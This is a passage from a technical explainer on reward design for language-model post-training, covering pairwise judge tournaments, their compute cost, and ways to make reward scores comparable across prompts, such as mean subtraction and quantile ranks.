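Xu and colleagues also used each of the 20 models in turn as the only opponent and ranked all the models by their win rates against it. Only 20% of the models had the same rank in all 20 lists. On average, 61% kept their rank from one list to another. For example, GPT-4o ranked above GPT-4 Turbo when the opponent was Llama 3 70B (win rates of 68% and 67%) but below it when the opponent was Claude 3 Opus (68% and 72%).

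Some of this instability comes from chance rather than cycles, because many of the models are so close that small random differences can change their order. Xu and colleagues also found no cycle in the models' overall win rates. Using a single opponent gave a rank correlation with human votes of 95.0%, and combining the results of all pairings raised it to 96.4%. The gain is small, perhaps because averaging over hundreds of prompts already removes most inconsistencies. A training reward usually depends on a handful of comparisons for one prompt, so cycles may matter more in training.

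### Tournaments

If there are too many pairs to compare them all, developers can compare only some of them. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested five ways of ranking a group of eight outputs. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to plan trips with tools such as map search. The judge read each output's reasoning and tool calls as well as the final answer, and saw each pair in both orders.

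The method that takes the least compute compares seven sampled outputs with the greedy response, which is the eighth member of the group. A round robin, which compares every output with every other, takes the most. Three methods fall in between: a Swiss tournament, single elimination (an output drops out after one loss), and double elimination (an output drops out after two).

When ordinary elimination pairs outputs at random, the second-best of eight meets the best before the final with probability 3/7, even if the judge never makes a mistake. To reduce this dependence on chance, Zhang and colleagues first compare every output with the greedy response, then use the results to keep the strongest outputs apart in the early rounds. They call this seeded single elimination.

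The table shows win rates against answers from strong proprietary models. Trips were divided into five subtasks with 50 test queries each. The last two columns show the search for nearby places separately from the average of the other four subtasks.

| Method | Comparisons | All subtasks | Nearby places | Other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | – | 16.4 | 29.7 | 13.1 |
| Greedy response only | 7 | 27.8 | 41.3 | 24.4 |
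| Swiss tournament | 12 | 28.3 | 43.0 | 24.6 |
| Double elimination | 14 | 30.2 | 52.4 | 24.6 |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 32.5 | 69.9 | 23.2 |
| Round robin | 28 | 32.9 | 66.3 | 24.5 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that seeded single elimination is nearly as good as a round robin and takes half the compute. The overall averages support this, but the whole advantage over a single greedy opponent comes from one subtask, nearby places. On the other four, seven comparisons worked as well as 28. The gap on nearby places is large, but with 50 queries, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points, and training runs also vary. The benefit of more opponents may range from large to none, depending on the task.

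Larger groups made a bigger difference. With seeded elimination, the average win rate rose from 20.8% for groups of two to 32.5% for eight and 41.8% for 16. Ranking 16 outputs this way takes 30 comparisons, about as many as a round robin of eight, which reached only 32.9%. The policy has to write twice as many outputs, but for a similar number of judge calls, ranking more outputs roughly seems to work better than ranking fewer exactly.

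Ordinary GRPO, in which the judge scores each output separately, stayed at 16.4%, no better than the starting model. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to scores bunching together as outputs improve, for example between 0.8 and 0.9, until the judge's random errors are as large as the real differences. But the judge in the GRPO run received only the final answers, so part of the gap may come from judging the reasoning and tool use. One of the two evaluators, Qwen3-Max, was also the training judge. The automatic evaluation agreed with human verdicts in 73.9% of cases across the travel tasks and a second benchmark of research tasks.

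Ranking within the group also works when the policy is very weak. In one run, Zhang and colleagues skipped supervised fine-tuning on travel data, and the policy's win rate on nearby places rose from zero to 71% after 160 steps. Win-or-lose rewards against a fixed strong reference would have given this policy almost nothing to learn from at first.

Yang and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen model to write research reports. They ran several single-elimination tournaments with new random pairings each time, and gave a point for each win. After one pass through the data, the run with three tournaments, which took 21 judge calls per prompt, scored 52.3 on the benchmark, while the run that judged all 28 pairs scored 46.3. After the second pass, the three-tournament run had fallen to 47.8 and the all-pairs run had risen to 50.6.

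Four tournaments use 28 calls, as many as comparing all pairs. They scored the same as all-pairs comparison after one pass and 4.5 points higher after two. The gain could be real, since repeated elimination gives extra weight to the best outputs. But each setting had only one training run, and the reversal with three tournaments suggests that runs vary by several points. The same model also served as training judge and evaluator.

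### When more opponents are worth the cost

With a reward model, developers may as well use every opponent they have, because each response needs only one score. Comparing responses with a judge can take much longer. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, scoring each report separately took 11.5 hours of training, while comparing all pairs took 88.6. A single tournament took 59.7 hours, even with only seven calls per prompt, probably because the judge has to read two long reports at once and each round has to wait for the previous one.

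If developers can afford more calls, new opponents are usually a better use of them than repeated votes. Suppose an output meets n random opponents and the judge votes v times on each pair. The variance of its estimated win rate is then

a/n + b/(nv),

where a measures how much its chance of winning varies between opponents and b measures the randomness of a single vote. With a fixed budget of nv calls, the b term stays the same, while the a term shrinks as n grows. A second call with the order reversed can still be worthwhile, since position bias is often large.

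Adding opponents helps most when a single opponent would leave many outputs tied, or when the judge weighs conflicting criteria. It helps less when outputs differ so clearly that almost any opponent would separate them. For groups of eight, seeded elimination or a few references is a sensible start, and a small trial can show whether a full round robin changes the ranking enough to justify twice as many calls.

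Adding opponents doesn't correct a bias that the judge applies in every comparison. If a response with headings gets a bonus equal to one point of reward, it beats an equally good response without them 73% of the time, whether it is compared with one such opponent or 64. When the opponents are the policy's own samples, the bonus stops mattering once every output has headings. A bonus for length can keep mattering, because an output can always be longer than the rest of its group. Yang and colleagues also warn that tournaments don't eliminate the judge's errors.

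Comparing the policy's samples with each other also can't show whether the winner is good. If all eight answers to a factual question are wrong, the most persuasive one still wins all its comparisons, and training makes it more likely. A correct reference answer would show the judge that all eight are wrong.

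## Comparing scores across prompts

When a policy's own samples are compared with each other, every prompt has about the same range of win rates, no matter how much the outputs differ. Subtracting a reference reward keeps the differences at their original size, so a prompt with varied outputs gets more extreme scores than one with similar outputs. With either method, the same score can mean different things on different prompts.

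"Comparable" can refer to three separate claims:

- The prompt offset is gone, so adding a constant to all rewards for one prompt doesn't change its scores.
- The spread is equal, so a given score is equally hard to reach on every prompt.
- Equal scores are equally valuable, so a developer would accept a point less on one prompt for a point more on another.

Subtracting the reward of a reference response removes the offset specific to each prompt, but the spread of scores can still differ from prompt to prompt. The level of the scores is comparable across prompts only if the reference is equally good on every prompt.

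### Two prompts, six scores

Suppose prompt A is a factual question and prompt B asks for a eulogy. The SFT model's rewards are normally distributed on both.

| Reward | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT mean | 2 | −4 |
| SFT standard deviation | 0.5 | 2 |
| Policy's output | 2.8 | −2 |
| Stronger model's answer | 3.0 | 1 |
| Preferred response in the dataset | 2.3 | −4.5 |

On which prompt did the policy do better? The answer depends on the score.

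| Score | A | B | Higher | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reward | 2.8 | −2 | A | None, because of the offset |
| Minus SFT mean | +0.8 | +2 | B | How far is the output above the SFT model's average? |
| Minus SFT 85th percentile | +0.28 | −0.07 | A | Does it reach the SFT model's best 15%? |
| Minus stronger model's answer | −0.2 | −3 | A | How far is it behind the stronger model? |
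| Minus preferred response | +0.5 | +2.5 | B | How far is it ahead of the response people chose? |
| Quantile rank | 95% | 84% | A | What share of SFT responses does it outscore? |

If we add 6 to every reward for B, the raw reward of its output becomes 4 and B moves above A. The other five rows stay the same, and the order still differs among them.

Much of the disagreement comes from the references. The stronger model's answer is 5 points above the SFT mean on B and 1 point above it on A, so an average SFT response would score −5 on B and −1 on A. The preferred response is at the SFT model's 73rd percentile on A and its 40th on B, so the +2.5 on B is partly due to a weak reference.

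### What subtraction leaves behind

Centering on the SFT mean also removes any real difference in quality between the SFT model's answers to the two prompts. Comparisons within prompts can't show how much of the 6-point gap between the two SFT means is real and how much is an offset. If 4 points are real, the output on A is 2.8 points better than the output on B, even though the output on B scores higher relative to the SFT mean.

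The spread is a different problem because its unit has a fixed meaning. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a one-point gap between two responses means that people prefer the higher-scoring one 73% of the time, whatever the prompt. So if the reward model is right, people see clearer differences between the eulogies than between the factual answers.

But the spread also determines how far training moves the policy on each prompt. With normally distributed rewards, the KL-penalized optimum raises the average reward by σ²/β, at a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²). For β = 1, the average rises by 0.25 points on A and by 4 points on B, and the KL divergence from the SFT model is 16 times as large on B. Subtracting a reference score doesn't change any of this. B's output at −2 ends up exactly as likely as it was under the SFT model, because −2 is halfway between the old average of −4 and the new average of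 0. A's output becomes about twice as likely, despite its smaller lead over the SFT mean.

Dividing by each prompt's SFT standard deviation evens this out. The outputs then score 1.6 and 1.0, and for β = 1 the average rises by one standard deviation on both prompts. On the original reward scale, the KL weight becomes 0.5β for A and 2β for B, so choosing to divide is also a decision about where the policy should move.

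### Scoring by quantile rank

Quantile ranks go further and discard everything except the order:

rank(x, y) = share of SFT responses to x that score below r(x, y), counting ties as half.

Balashankar and colleagues call this the calibrated reward. They prove that it stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation of a prompt's rewards. We could add 6 to B's rewards, double them or exponentiate them, and its output would still rank at 84%. When ties are negligible, the ranks of SFT responses are uniform on every prompt, so 15% of the responses rank above 0.85.

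However, ranks don't reflect margins. A's output outscores 95% of SFT responses, but mostly by less than a point or so. Averaging the Bradley–Terry probabilities instead, as Preference as Reward does, gives a 68% chance that people would prefer A's output to a random SFT response, and a 77% chance for B's output. The rank and the average probability are both win rates against the SFT model, yet they put the prompts in opposite order. I'd trust the average probability more if the reward model's margins are accurate, and the rank more if only its ordering is.

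Ranks also barely rise with reward near the top. An output on B with a reward of 2 outscores 99.9% of SFT responses, so another 4 points of reward would raise its rank by only about 0.001.

In practice, developers estimate the rank from K sampled responses. Balashankar and colleagues use a standard inequality to bound the error. With 100 samples, there is a 95% chance that the estimated ranks of all possible outputs are within 0.14 of the true ones. The typical error for a single output is much smaller, about 0.02 for A's and 0.04 for B's. With 20 samples per prompt, B's output would tie with or overtake A's about a fifth of the time, compared with about 1% with 100 samples.

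### One baseline for every prompt

Like the method of Brantley and colleagues, *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* fits the policy to single responses by least squares. The fit requires β log Z(x), the reward above which the KL-penalized optimum makes a response more likely than it was under the SFT model. With raw rewards, Z(x) is hard to estimate because it depends heavily on rare responses with very high rewards. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre calculate that a usable estimate would take around 10⁴⁰ samples if rewards follow a standard normal distribution and β = 0.1.

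Replacing the reward with its rank removes the difficulty. Since ranks have the same distribution on every prompt, Z is the same number everywhere:

Z = β(exp(1/β) − 1).

For β = 0.1, β log Z is 0.77, so training makes a response more likely if it outscores more than 77% of SFT responses, and less likely otherwise. The target probability of A's output is 5.8 times its probability under the SFT model, and the target for B's output is twice its SFT probability. A given β also has the same meaning in every domain, whatever the scale of the original rewards. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy's outputs outscore 90% of SFT responses on average, which is close to the average for the best of 11 sampled SFT responses.

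Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre compared the method with three others that also learn from a fixed set of responses. DPO and SimPO use only which of two responses is better, while REBEL fits the difference between their rewards. REBEL is the most informative comparison because taking differences removes the offset but leaves the spread unequal. Each method had the same tuning budget, with 225 trained models. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

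| Starting model and dataset | Quantile rank | REBEL | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 50.6 | 46.3 | 47.7 | 49.2 |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 49.8 | 39.5 | 39.4 | 47.0 |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 44.4 | 40.7 | 42.1 | 44.0 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8 | 31.5 | 38.8 | 38.8 |

The rank method beat REBEL by 4 to 10 points, but its lead over SimPO was small or absent. It's unclear how much of the gain over REBEL comes from equal spread, because the rank method also learns from one response at a time instead of pairs, and its scores are bounded.

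The models in the table also used surprisingly few references, with one per prompt on Magpie-Air and three on UltraFeedback. With one reference, the estimated rank is always 0 or 1, which is a very crude score. The models' good results therefore didn't come from measuring each response's rank precisely.

On LeetCode programming problems, where the reward is the share of tests a program passes, the rank method reached an average pass rate of 32.7%, against 30.2% for DPO and 26.1% for REBEL. These rewards already share a scale across prompts, so there was no offset to remove. Programs often tie, which leaves the ranks unevenly spread. The paper derives a separate version of Z for rewards with only a few possible values.

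### One shaping function for every prompt

Balashankar and colleagues use the same property in *InfAlign*. They start from the observation that developers often sample several responses from the finished model and show users only the best. Training a policy for this use should put less weight on its average response and more on its good ones, which requires a different shaping function.

The same shaping function can be used for every prompt when it is applied to ranks, whereas with raw rewards the right function would depend on each prompt's reward distribution. Balashankar and colleagues prove that, with ranks, the win rate and the KL divergence at the optimum depend only on the shaping function, β and the number of samples, not on the SFT model or the reward model. They could therefore choose a function by calculation, without training anything. For a rank u, exp(5u) works well when the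 model samples two responses, and exp(10u) when it samples four.

They trained PaLM 2 models with PPO, estimating ranks from 100 SFT samples per prompt. With four samples at test time, the shaped ranks improved the win rate over the best competing method by up to 3% on helpfulness and 8% on summaries. With a single response at test time, plain ranks did better than the alternatives at the same KL divergence on helpfulness and harmlessness, and about as well on summaries. The judge was a larger reward model that agrees with human labels about 77% of the time. It was trained on the same preference datasets as the training reward, so it may share some of that reward's errors.

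Plain ranks also did about as well as GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the policy's own group. So equalizing the spread plausibly matters more than using ranks to do it.

Balashankar and colleagues also checked how much the spread varies in practice. They scored 100 SFT responses to each of ten prompts and plotted the scores against their ranks. On most prompts the points were far from a straight diagonal, and the distance varied by prompt. They call such a reward model miscalibrated, which is slightly unfair because the Bradley–Terry model doesn't require rewards to be evenly spread. But the variation between prompts does mean that one fixed shaping function would treat them differently.

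### Deciding when to stop sampling

The value of a common scale is clearest in a stopping rule, which has to weigh reward against quantities measured in other units. In *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026) sample a batch of responses to a prompt, then use the best score to decide whether a second batch is worth the computation and delay. They point out that it is unclear what subtracting a delay from a raw reward would mean.

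They convert rewards to ranks among the language model's own responses to the prompt. If the best response so far has rank u, then N more samples raise the best rank on average by

N/(N + 1) − u + u^(N+1)/(N + 1).

Suppose the outputs on A and B are the best of their first batches. Ten more samples would raise the best rank by 0.013 on A and by 0.081 on B. If each sample carries a penalty of 0.002, the penalty for ten is 0.02, so the rule stops sampling on A and continues on B.

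Jacobson and colleagues simulated this with stored rewards for 24 combinations of language model, reward model and dataset, using the same penalty settings for all 24. When delay carried no penalty, their rule matched the quality of always taking the best of 40 while generating 10% fewer responses. With exact ranks it would have saved 25%, so estimating ranks from a small first batch lost more than half of the possible saving. When delay was penalized, the savings ranged from nothing to 28%, depending on how delay grew with batch size.

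Ranks aren't always the right choice for comparing scores across prompts. Some rewards, such as whether a program works, are already comparable. Jacobson and colleagues note that in this case, using ranks optimizes performance relative to each prompt, while using the original reward optimizes average accuracy. A program in the top 5% of attempts at a hard problem may still fail.

### Which prompt is harder?

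*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* explains that a prompt offset shifts the mean reward without affecting the optimal policy, so it can make any prompt look easy or hard. The SFT means of 2 and −4 therefore don't show that B is the harder prompt. Average reward can indicate difficulty only if rewards have common reference points, for instance if 0 means that a program fails every test and 1 means that it passes them all.

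None of the usual corrections recovers a prompt's difficulty. Subtracting the SFT mean gives every prompt an SFT average of zero, and using quantile ranks gives every prompt an SFT average of one half. The SFT model's win rate against a stronger model's answers does vary between prompts, but it measures how far the SFT model is behind the stronger one, and a prompt may be hard for both.

### Uses that need comparable scores

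Fixed thresholds are the clearest case. The table shows how many SFT responses would pass three different ones.

| Threshold | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reward above 0 | Over 99.9% | 2% |
| More than 1 point above the SFT mean | 2% | 31% |
| Quantile rank above 0.85 | 15% | 15% |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends a separate calibration step before developers use reward scores to route prompts between models or block unsafe responses. But a single curve that turns scores into probabilities gives every response with a score of −2 the same probability, whatever the prompt. To correct for offsets between prompts, the calibration must also take the prompt into account.

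Pooled selection is just as sensitive. Suppose we sample equally many SFT responses to A and B and keep the top 10% overall. If we select by raw reward, over 99% of the selected responses answer A. If we first subtract the SFT means, over 99% answer B. If we select by rank within each prompt, half answer each. Centering therefore replaces an imbalance toward A with one toward B, which may help explain why Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that it can make selection worse.

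A pooled standard deviation has a similar problem. The centered rewards for A and B together have a standard deviation of about 1.46. Dividing by it leaves A's scores varying only a quarter as much as B's, so B still dominates the updates.

Filtering prompts can also require comparable scores. *R.I.P* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) assumes that bad prompts lead to varied and poor responses, so it measures the reward of each prompt's rejected response and the gap between that reward and the preferred response's. The gap doesn't depend on the offset, but the rejected response's reward does. B would look suspicious on both measures, but if 6 were added to its rewards, only the gap would still look suspicious. Filtering is simpler when answers are either right or wrong, because a cutoff on the success rate means the same thing on every prompt. *ReNCE* (2026), a method for training models to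 reason, keeps only prompts on which at least half the current attempts fail, and permanently drops those with a success rate above 80%.

When developers compare two policies' reported average rewards, the offsets cancel if both policies answered the same prompts, even without a reference. They don't cancel if the prompts differ. Unequal spread affects the comparison in both cases. Suppose a new policy gains 1 point on B and loses 0.5 on A. Its average reward rises by 0.25, but its average rank falls by 0.06, because half a point is a full standard deviation on A. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) evaluates policies by their win rate against a comparator policy, which at least stops a few prompts with huge rewards from determining the average.

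Other uses compare responses only within a prompt, so they don't need scores that are comparable across prompts. In *RAFT*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) sample several responses to each prompt, keep the one with the highest reward and fine-tune the model on those winners. They treat each prompt separately partly because the reward model learned from comparisons within prompts. Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores, or multiplying them by a positive number, doesn't change which response wins. The same is true when users are shown the best of a fixed number of samples. Plain subtraction in a policy gradient doesn't need comparable levels either, although the spread of a prompt's scores still determines how far the policy moves on that prompt.

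### Asking people to compare across prompts

The choice of reference response cannot determine whether equal scores on different prompts are equally valuable. Even an accurate Bradley–Terry reward measures how consistently people choose one response over another, not how much the choice matters to them. A typo in a eulogy may produce a large gap in reward because nearly everyone prefers the version without it, while a subtle error in a medical answer may produce a small gap because few people notice it.

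Developers could collect comparisons between responses to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) observes that the theory doesn't require both responses to answer the same prompt. If people judge whether a factual answer is better for its prompt than a eulogy is for its own, the two prompts' offsets no longer cancel, and the labels determine the difference between them.

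The paper also shows that, with normally distributed rewards, responses to different prompts differ more in reward on average than responses to the same prompt. Larger differences make labels more reliable. If the whole gap between A and B were real, two random responses to A would differ by about 0.6 points, two responses to B by about 2.3, and a response to A and a response to B by about 6. But a label that is almost certain in advance adds little information, and a label that ranks a factual answer above a eulogy doesn't help the reward model tell two eulogies apart. Comparisons across prompts would therefore have to supplement comparisons within a prompt, and they are useful only if people can agree on what makes a eulogy as good as a correct factual answer.
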